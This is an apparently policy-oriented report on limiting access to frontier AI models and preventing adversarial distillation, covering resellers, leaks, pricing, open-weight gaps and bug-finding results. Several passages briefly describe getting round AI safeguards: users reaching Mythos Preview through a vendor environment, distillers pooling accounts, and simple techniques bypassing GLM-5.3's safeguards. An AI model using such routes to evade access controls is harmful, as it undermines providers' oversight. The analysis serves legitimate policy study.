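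ASIS International describes a committee's investigation of public code that translates requests between the formats of OpenAI, Claude and Gemini. Programmers had copied and modified two of these repositories about 11,000 times. Operators build on such code to run services for major customers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University. Many employees and students just want a good programming assistant, so being a customer of these services does not prove distillation.

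Fewer people can use this route to reach restricted models. Approved customers can use Mythos through the large cloud platforms, but the platforms can't add customers whom Anthropic hasn't approved. The developer stops knowing who the final user is mainly when an approved customer resells access or builds a product for others.

### Products built on the model

A distiller can also question a model through a product that another company has built on it. Suppose an approved company sells a programming assistant to 200,000 people, who each ask five questions a day. A distiller opens 500 accounts and asks 20 questions a day from each. Those 10,000 questions are about 1% of the product's traffic, and in 120 days they yield 1.2 million answers. The developer of the underlying model sees only one approved customer whose use has grown slightly.

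The product company can more easily notice the 500 accounts, but it has less reason to look for them because they bring in subscription revenue and the copied model belongs to someone else.

There is no public case of a distiller working through a product that another company built on a developer's model. The closest documented case involves Anthropic's own Claude Code, which MiniMax distilled in late 2025 and also used for internal programming, according to the three agencies. How much a distiller could collect through a customer's product would depend on how freely users can write their own instructions. It could collect a lot from a programming assistant that answers almost any technical question, but very little from a product that only issues fraud alerts. Anthropic has so far refused to approve products that let clients prompt Mythos directly, which also limits distillation.

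### Foreign-owned subsidiaries and later owners

OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Financial Times reported the sales in July 2026, and The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* says they were entirely legal. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military, but the list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchasing.

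The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares the developers' policies. Google allows use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI doesn't serve Hong Kong, but it accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic has the strictest policy, which excludes majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate.

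In June, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. It disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. This is the clearest known case of a provider suspecting customers it had knowingly accepted. However, OpenAI's suspicion is not proof, and none of the reports accuses the Baidu or Tencent subsidiaries of distillation. Selling openly to such companies also had an advantage, because OpenAI knew whose access to cut off, whereas Anthropic, which refused to sell to Alibaba, had to trace almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

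There is precedent in the spyware industry for companies moving when one country tightens its rules. The Atlantic Council describes how QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The think tank argues that lists of countries and company names stay fixed while corporate structures change.

A company may also change owners after passing the checks. If a Chinese AI company bought an approved testing firm, Anthropic's rule would end the firm's access, but the buyer would still acquire the firm's computers and every model answer saved on them. No public case shows a change of ownership leading to distillation.

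### Leaks by employees and contractors

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

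Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes such an environment as a computer system reserved for outside suppliers. The company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment, according to The Next Web. A week after the first report, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, said that three people had gained access, and that Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no other such problems.

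The contractor was Anthropic's supplier, not a member of Glasswing, so checking the members more carefully would not have prevented the leak. None of the reports mentions distillation, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. But the group had access for at least two weeks, long enough for a distiller making 10,000 requests a day to collect 140,000 answers, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

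David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access, he said, and every addition to the list made a leak more likely. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

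$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If we assume that each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking ($p$), the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% for 25 users and 86% for 2,000. Anthropic's limit of 25 users per organisation in its top cyber tier therefore makes a leak from any one organisation much less likely. But 200 organisations at that limit would have 5,000 users, and the chance of at least one leak among them would be over 99%.

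Lindner also concluded that if a group of hobbyists could reach the model, China must already have breached it. The incident shows only that a skilled intelligence service might have done so. Distillation would also require a borrowed login to carry heavy traffic for weeks without anyone noticing, which Anthropic's rule on weekly key changes now makes harder.

### Distillation that providers permit

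Providers also sell distillation as a service. In October 2024 OpenAI added a feature to its API that saved a large model's answers and let the customer train a smaller OpenAI model on them. Amazon announced a similar service that December for models on its cloud platform, including some of Anthropic's. In both cases the customer could use the smaller model on the seller's servers but not download it.

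Suppose an insurer has a large model answer 50,000 customer letters. Training a smaller model from the same provider on those answers would be an ordinary use of the service. If the insurer instead used the answers to train an open-weight model and sold that model as a general assistant, it would break the ban on competing models. The requests, answers and training method could be identical in both cases. The provider can't distinguish the two cases by looking at the traffic because the difference depends on what the insurer does afterwards.

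Each AI company sets its own rules on distillation in its contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to develop competing models but allow exceptions, according to AsiaOne, while Anthropic's terms require Anthropic's permission. A provider could also permit distillation for one customer and forbid it for another.

Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants the US government to step in only when there is fraud. He argues that breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, but that fake identities and systematic evasion of security controls can fall under computer-crime and wire-fraud laws. This distinction fits the campaigns that used thousands of false accounts, but it does little about an approved company that uses its own name, pays its bills and secretly trains on the model's answers, unless the company lied to get approved.

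The provider might also claim that the customer took its trade secrets. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, argues that a model's answers are not trade secrets and that it would be hard to prove how they contributed to a rival model. Fedasiuk answers this kind of objection by arguing that the secret is the model's underlying behaviour, which a rival can extract only through millions of conversations. His theory fits a large campaign better than a customer that saved a few thousand answers. Even if a court accepted it, the provider would still face the problem of proof that Maldonado describes.

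### Whether a ban can work against lawful customers

Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation is technically unenforceable because anyone who receives a model's answers, "including legitimate customers", can rearrange them into training data. A customer that can use an answer can normally copy it, and the training then happens outside the provider's control. Fedasiuk adds that even a successful ban would protect two or three leading companies while harming every other AI developer.

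This is convincing as an argument about prevention, and identity checks don't overcome it. But a ban can still discourage large-scale copying without stopping every instance. Fedasiuk himself defends sanctions on this ground, accepting that some developers would evade them but expecting them to raise the cost of copying and reduce its scale. A provider can more usefully ask how far it can reduce the amount or value of what a dishonest customer collects.

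Selling only finished results, such as patches and security alerts, most reduces their value for distillation. The customer can't choose its own questions or ask the model to explain its reasoning, so it can't collect general training data. But a customer that used Anthropic's Claude Security to scan 5,000 projects with 20 flaws each would still have 100,000 labelled examples, which might be enough to train a specialised tool for finding flaws. The loss would be limited to cybersecurity, though that is where Anthropic restricts Mythos most carefully.

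Volume limits reduce the amount. Their effect depends on how closely the provider fits them to the customer's legitimate needs.

| Daily limit | Time to collect 1.2 million answers | Time to collect 16 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 3.3 years | 44 years |
| 10,000 requests | 120 days | 4.4 years |
| 100,000 requests | 12 days | 160 days |

A limit of 1,000 requests would seriously hinder a distiller, and it might suit a small testing firm for most of the year. But an AI agent can send hundreds of requests in a single job, and a company under attack may suddenly need far more than usual. A provider could let a customer exceed its limit after a phone call, which is practical with 300 customers but not with 100,000. Even a low limit doesn't stop a rival that needs only a few thousand good answers in a narrow field.

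The contract could let an independent auditor check where the customer stores the model's answers, who has received copies, and what data the customer has used to train its own models. Audits should work reasonably well for a bank, which is used to auditors and has a reputation to lose, but they would work badly for a subsidiary whose parent company trains its models in another country and refuses to open its records.

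A provider could also check the model of a rival it suspects of distillation for traces of its own model. According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, though it isn't clear whether he meant deliberate marks or just familiar phrases. Maldonado wants the government to support better watermarking. To trace a leak to one customer, the provider would have to mark each customer's answers differently, which is more feasible with a short customer list. The mark would also have to survive paraphrasing and training.

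Fedasiuk points out that the evidence for distillation attacks has so far come from the companies that say they are the victims. He wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, or an independent body to learn how to verify their claims. The verifier would also have to distinguish distillers from developers whose training data happened to include model answers from the open internet. An approved customer accused of distillation would need this outside check too, because otherwise its provider would both make the accusation and decide whether it was true.

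The Atlantic Council's main proposal is to make resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners at every step of the resale chain. An aggregator would have to identify its customers, and any customer that resold access would have to identify its own. The Atlantic Council also wants officials to track directors and controlling owners, because people from a restricted company can move to a new one that isn't restricted.

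Disclosure would have revealed little about the Singapore subsidiaries, whose owners OpenAI and Google already knew. It would help more with smaller resellers, whose final customers the developer may not know. Resellers would have a commercial reason to resist, since a developer with their full customer list could approach those customers directly. Resellers could instead give the list to an independent auditor, who would tell the developer only about customers that fail the ownership rule.

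Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. The bill would require officials to identify companies that carry out extraction attacks and those that supply networks of fraudulent accounts. Officials could then add these companies, and certain majority-owned affiliates, to the list of foreign entities that face US export restrictions. Cloud providers and API resellers would have to screen their customers for these names. Industry groups have already objected to the cost. Screening would also miss an approved company that nobody had yet accused.

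Sellers could catch some of these cases by comparing records, as the September advisory recommends. But American AI developers share little of this information, partly because they are unsure what competition law allows. Just Security recommends that the US competition authorities issue guidance like their 2014 statement that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Comparing records would still not expose a customer that sent only normal requests and sold the answers later.

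## Price and premium subscriptions as restrictions

A provider can limit the use of a model by charging a lot for it, without vetting anyone. Providers bill API customers by the token, at one rate for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher rate for the text the model writes (output). A high rate mainly restricts how much people use a model, because small amounts stay cheap. At the current price of Anthropic's strongest model, a 2,000-token request with a 2,000-token reply costs about ten cents, and a million of these exchanges cost $96,000.

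### What the strongest models cost

Anthropic charges vetted customers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2, the public version, costs the same. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists its top Gemini models at half that price. A promotion had lowered the Gemini prices to $2 and $10 until 30 November.

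| Model | Who can buy it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026, reported price) | Project Glasswing members | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted customers | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General customers | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specially approved customers | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind (life sciences) | Trusted-access customers | $10 | $50 |
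| GPT-6.2 Astra | General customers | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | General customers | $4 | $20 |

Some earlier models cost far more. OpenAI's o1-pro, from 2025, cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, according to ScriptByAI, a site that compares AI prices. Its successor, o3-pro, cost $20 and $80.

Individuals can pay a flat monthly fee instead. The most expensive plans cost $200 or more.

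| Plan | Monthly price | Usage limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Ten times the weekly usage of the Pro plan; Fable can take up to half of it |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | A fixed allowance, with no five-hour limit in OpenAI's work and coding tools |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | The same arrangement with the largest allowance, plus the fastest versions of some models |
| Google AI Ultra, upper level | $199.99 | Twenty times the usage of the AI Pro plan, with five-hour and weekly limits |

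The companies state these allowances as multiples of a cheaper plan's, not in tokens, so a subscriber can't work out the price per token in advance.

Cheaper plans give little or no access to the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that free users can't use Fable, and that subscribers to Pro, the lowest paid plan for individuals, have to buy usage credits for it. In the Gemini app, Gemini 4 Carbon comes only with the Ultra plans, which start at $99.99, according to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. OpenAI estimates that subscribers to its Plus plan can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours. Subscription levels therefore work much like access tiers, except that customers qualify by paying.

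### The distiller's bill

The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 made about 16 million exchanges. If a distiller makes $E$ exchanges, each with $n_{in}$ input tokens and $n_{out}$ output tokens, and the prices per million tokens are $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$, the bill is

$$\text{cost} = E \times \frac{n_{in}\,p_{in} + n_{out}\,p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A short exchange, such as a distiller asking a mathematics question and saving the worked solution, might have 2,000 tokens each way. An exchange with a programming agent is much longer, perhaps 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, because the software sends the model a large part of the project and the session so far. The table shows what 16 million exchanges of each kind would cost at list prices.

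| Price per million tokens, input and output | Short exchanges | Long exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $150 and $600 (o1-pro, 2025) | $24 million | $168 million |
| $25 and $125 (Mythos Preview) | $4.8 million | $30 million |
| $20 and $100 (GPT-6 Cyber) | $3.8 million | $24 million |
| $8 and $40 (Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | $1.5 million | $9.6 million |
| $4 and $20 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | $0.8 million | $4.8 million |

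A careful distiller would pay less than this. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batch processing, in which the customer sends many requests at once and waits for the results. That would cut the bill for short exchanges to about $770,000 at the current Mythos price. In long sessions, most of the input repeats what the model has already read, and the provider can keep that text in a cache. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists rates for the 5.2 models of $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. If 45,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from the cache and the distiller stores the rest, the bill for long exchanges falls from $9.6 million to about $4.1 million.

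AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training, but the number of chips they use gives a rough idea. According to MindStudio, a company that makes software for building AI agents, OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.8 million a day. The bill for short exchanges at today's Mythos price would pay for about eight hours of training, and the bill for long exchanges would pay for two days. If training took three months, it would cost about $430 million, and even the $30 million bill at Mythos Preview's price would add only 7% to that.

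Many distillers have smaller budgets than OpenAI. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, though that figure is disputed. Sixteen million long exchanges at $8 and $40 would cost considerably more. But DeepSeek made only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and these would cost about $90,000 at today's price even if all of them were long.

The same prices are a serious obstacle for a student. A student with $200 could buy about 2,080 short exchanges or 330 long ones, enough for a class project but not to build a large dataset. A university group that wanted ten billion tokens of worked solutions, the size of the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, would pay $400,000 for the output alone, or half that with batch processing. Anthropic says academic discounts may be available but doesn't publish a rate.

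A firm with ten programmers who each make 100 long exchanges a day would pay $600 a day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. Caching could reduce this to about $65,000, which is still a large expense for a company of that size. At Mythos Preview's price, the firm would have paid about $470,000 before any discount.

Price therefore stops students, university groups and many small firms from using the strongest models heavily, but it doesn't stop a large company that wants to distil them. It's no better at preventing misuse, since an attacker who needs twenty short answers pays about $2. Anthropic would have to multiply its prices by 65 to raise the distiller's bill for short exchanges from $1.5 million to $100 million, and the small firm would then pay nearly $10 million a year.

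### Flat-rate subscriptions and pooled accounts

A subscriber who uses the whole allowance can pay much less per token than an API customer. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it cited a user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted by Willison, 2025). If that usage was worth $20,000 and fell within one month, the user paid one cent per dollar of usage. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

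That user was an extreme case, and the limits are now tighter. But even a much smaller discount would help a distiller. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription includes $2,000 worth of tokens. The 16 million short exchanges would then take 768 monthly subscriptions and cost about $154,000 instead of $1.5 million. The long ones would take 4,800 subscriptions and cost $960,000.

According to SecureWorld, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in their September advisory that distillers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and pooled them. The agencies singled out StepFun, which they said organised its access around pools of employee accounts. Software spread the sessions evenly across the accounts, which would also make each account look more like an ordinary heavy user's. The agencies also describe distillers choosing among models, providers and routes partly by price, and proxy services that resell access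 at a fraction of the official rate. The list price may therefore be well above what a distiller pays.

Providers have some defences against pooling. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* prohibits subscribers from sharing their login details, reselling access or extracting data automatically. The agencies recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription.

Anthropic has also tied one of its usage limits to a form of verification. At the end of October it renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers, while more recently created accounts could still face it, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). 林 explains in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026) that an automated system verifies accounts partly from their history and payment records, and that confirming a phone number isn't enough. Keeping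 the limit on unverified accounts should hinder a distiller who keeps replacing banned accounts, because without it a new account could use its whole weekly allowance before the provider noticed anything odd. But a pool of real employees who have paid for months would probably pass verification.

Anthropic's plan comparison lists Fable but not Mythos, so pooling mainly gives access to Fable, the public model. Anthropic could make pooling less effective by charging all Fable users by the token, which it planned to do in the summer of 2026.

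### Scarce computing power

Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices, more because of a shortage of computing power than because of distillation. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the plan to concern over capacity, and its reversal in July to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers had little reason to pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that left out Anthropic's best model.

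Max and Team Premium subscribers kept access to Fable but could use it less. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that regular limits fell by 33% on 20 July, when a bonus period ended, and that subscribers could spend only half of the remainder on Fable. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for the model had been hard to manage.

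*Cut Off*, Anton Leicht's spring 2026 essay on access to AI, explains why such shortages matter more for AI than for ordinary software. Microsoft can supply another copy of a program for almost nothing. An AI model needs a lot of computation for every reply, and a chip serving one customer can't serve another at the same time. Leicht therefore calls access zero-sum, and he reports that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. New data centres add capacity, so access is closer to zero-sum in a given month than over the long run.

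When capacity is short, a provider can raise the price or limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic does some of both. In *What is the Max plan?*, Anthropic reserves the right to impose extra limits "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". Subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans have priority over Pro subscribers at busy times, and enterprise customers can negotiate their own limits. So a student who could afford a few more answers may still have to wait, while a large company gets them immediately.

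Research and training costs are another reason for high prices. Leicht argues that a developer can't easily recover its investment if a rival distils each new model within six months. Such a developer would want to charge as much as it can while its model is ahead. Without figures for what it costs to answer a request, outsiders can't tell how much of the price pays for computing and how much is profit.

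### Whether the prices are meant as a barrier

A provider that wanted to use price to limit access to dangerous abilities would charge more for the restricted version of a model. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2. Google's "Cyber Permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon also have the same list price as the ordinary versions, although the November promotion didn't cover them. GPT-6 Rosalind costs the same as GPT-6 Astra.

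Mythos has also become cheaper as it has become more capable. The price fell from a reported $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5.1, according to a rate card from Anthropic, and then to $8 and $40. Anthropic also gave Glasswing members usage credits, which suggests that it was not using price to restrict access.

The discounts are further evidence against the theory. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that it can finish within two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight hours, while the fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate. This pricing makes sense for shifting work to times when chips would otherwise be idle, but not as a defence against distillation, because distillers can usually wait eight hours for the discount, while programmers often can't. Anthropic also negotiates discounts for high-volume users, which favour the largest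 buyers.

GPT-6 Cyber is the exception, costing two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. But customers need special approval to buy it, so a high price would add little protection. OpenAI may be recovering the cost of training a model for a small market, or charging what security companies are willing to pay. Anthropic's billing for blocked requests looks more like a deliberate barrier.

Scarce computing power and commercial advantage explain the prices much better than deliberate exclusion does, but people who can't pay don't get access either way.

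### Does the newest capability stay expensive?

AI companies often find cheaper ways to provide an ability they already sell, so people without much money might only have to wait for prices to fall. Leicht accepts that Mythos-level abilities may be very cheap next year, but he thinks this misses the point, because Mythos's successor won't necessarily cost less than Mythos did. He writes that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years. If companies compete with one another, and defenders with attackers, many of them will need the best model available, not just a good one.

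Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored higher on most of the tests for which Anthropic reports both scores, including the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 (45.5% against 32.4%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (58.7% against 52.6%). With its safeguards off, it also beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and on protein design. A customer could therefore buy roughly the same ability for 60% less per token, though the saving on a finished job depends on how many tokens each model uses.

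The price per token at the frontier has also fallen since Leicht wrote, contrary to his prediction. Mythos 5.2 surpasses Mythos Preview and costs 68% less per token. OpenAI's prices have both risen and fallen. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 and $20. GPT-6 Astra then came out at $10 and $50, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost a fifth less than that. All of these models cost far less than o1-pro.

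Leicht's argument holds up better when cost is measured per finished job. CloudZero found that the price per token fell by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the cost of a finished job roughly doubled at the highest effort setting, so the newer model must have used about two and a half times as many tokens. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and at lower cost. According to MindStudio, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but estimated that each task cost about 75% more because of Astra's higher price.

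Subscription prices have also moved in both directions. Google cut the price of its top plan from $250 to $200 in May 2026, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O*, while OpenAI has added a $500 plan.

The falling price of older abilities is enough for some customers' needs but not all. A hospital can fix known kinds of flaws in its software with an older, cheaper model. But if attackers are using a newer model that finds flaws the older one misses, the hospital needs the newer one too, and has to pay to run it at the effort setting that finds the most. Leicht expects competition for scarce tokens to favour the customers who can turn them into revenue most effectively, which would put a hospital behind a software company even when both have passed the same checks.

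## How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a developer gives a new model only to vetted customers, and a rival wants to match it by distillation. The rival must wait until a comparable model goes on public sale ($W$ days), collect enough of its answers ($C$ days), and then train and release a model of its own ($R$ days). Counted from the day the vetted customers get the model, the rival's delay is

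$$D = W + C + R$$

The customer list affects only $W$, the wait. Account bans and volume limits can lengthen $C$, but a provider can use them on a public model too. If several providers have equal models, $W$ is the shortest of their waits. A developer that holds its model back for six months gains nothing against distillation if a competitor puts an equal one on sale the same week.

The rival might also get there without copying. If its own research would take $I$ days, it will have an equal model after $D$ or $I$ days, whichever is less, and the restriction buys

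$$\min(W+C+R,\ I) - \min(C+R,\ I)$$

Suppose a restriction keeps rivals from using a model for 60 days, and a rival then needs another 70 to collect the model's outputs, train on them and release its own model. A rival that would need 200 days without those outputs takes 130 days instead of 70, so the restriction buys all 60 days. It buys only 20 days against a rival that would need 90 without them, and none against one that would need 50.

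### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic says its head start ended with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without human help. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

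| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations | 0 |
| By 30 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears | 23 at most |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on public sale | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| By 17 September | GLM-5.3's weights are public | 163 at most |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It had released them by 17 September, when CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

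If Fable 5 was the first comparable model on public sale, the wait was 63 days, which left 66 days before the announcement for collecting, training and releasing. That is plausibly enough time, since the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, and Z.ai did not have to build GLM-5.3 from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, from June, and that "every gain comes from post-training".

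But Fable 5 may be the wrong starting point. GPT-5.5, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview in a simulated attack, was on general sale in the spring. Using GPT-5.5 instead shortens the wait from 63 days to at most 23. US agencies also say that Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable. If they are right, withholding Mythos Preview may have delayed Z.ai only slightly or not at all.

Exploit writing is a special case because neither Fable 5 nor the standard GPT-5.5 would readily do it. A distiller had to get past the filters, find a vetted customer willing to leak, or train the skill independently. Even so, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with the skill, appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, earlier than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came ten weeks later, though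 it is only one company's model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

In late June 2026, the best freely available model was GLM-5.2, which performed like closed models from November 2025 to February 2026 in the British government's cyber tests. Mythos Preview was a large jump beyond those closed models. Uren (2026) therefore dismissed the restriction too soon in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap.

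### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from two to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open model's weights came out.

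Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Raschka's figure for the current gap rises each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched Fable 5 and was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December.

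The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several cyber tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 performs as well on this index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from the estimate's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview launched. Only the later dates fit Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have similar skills.

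The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the models itself and got a similar answer. For its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at the 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the tasks and almost seven on the attack. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

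The choice of test can also change the result. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores of any model trained on them. Estimates that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

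### Why the gap doesn't measure the restriction

A restriction can make Raschka's gap look smaller because Raschka counts from the day a closed model goes on public sale. This leaves out the two months when only Glasswing members had Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and it had scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo's gap at release would have been 238 days instead of 175, even though Amazon would have released the same model on the same day.

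Barry's and Raschka's estimates both compare existing models, so neither measures how much of the gap the restriction caused. Nobody knows when GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly. The restriction could have added two months or nothing to a six-month gap.

Many other things affect the gap, including how many chips a developer has, how good its researchers are, and when it publishes its weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling the model through its own API on 23 October. Counting from that day would cut the gap at release from 64 days to 52. Permission to buy from the leader evidently doesn't explain the difference between Amazon and Moonshot. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud, yet its best open-weight model is about three months further behind than that of Moonshot, which Anthropic refuses to serve.

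### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic said that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. That total includes flaws that had not yet been fixed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

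Outsiders can't check most of this. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own product, the repair never appears in Anthropic's public records (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

Those records cover a separate project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software with its own models. The security-data company VulnCheck analysed them in November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to the people who maintain the software but not yet marked as fixed (Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The 217 fixes shouldn't be compared with the 10,000 discoveries, because the two counts cover different software.

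There is also an alternative to the figure of 217. Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger, with one entry per flaw, and a dashboard of totals. Their figures on 2 November were as follows.

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude models flagged, most of it unchecked |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 6,009 real bugs, including some that others had already reported or that maintainers won't fix |
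| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 that outside firms had checked and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not they answered the report |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 217 | Entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed |

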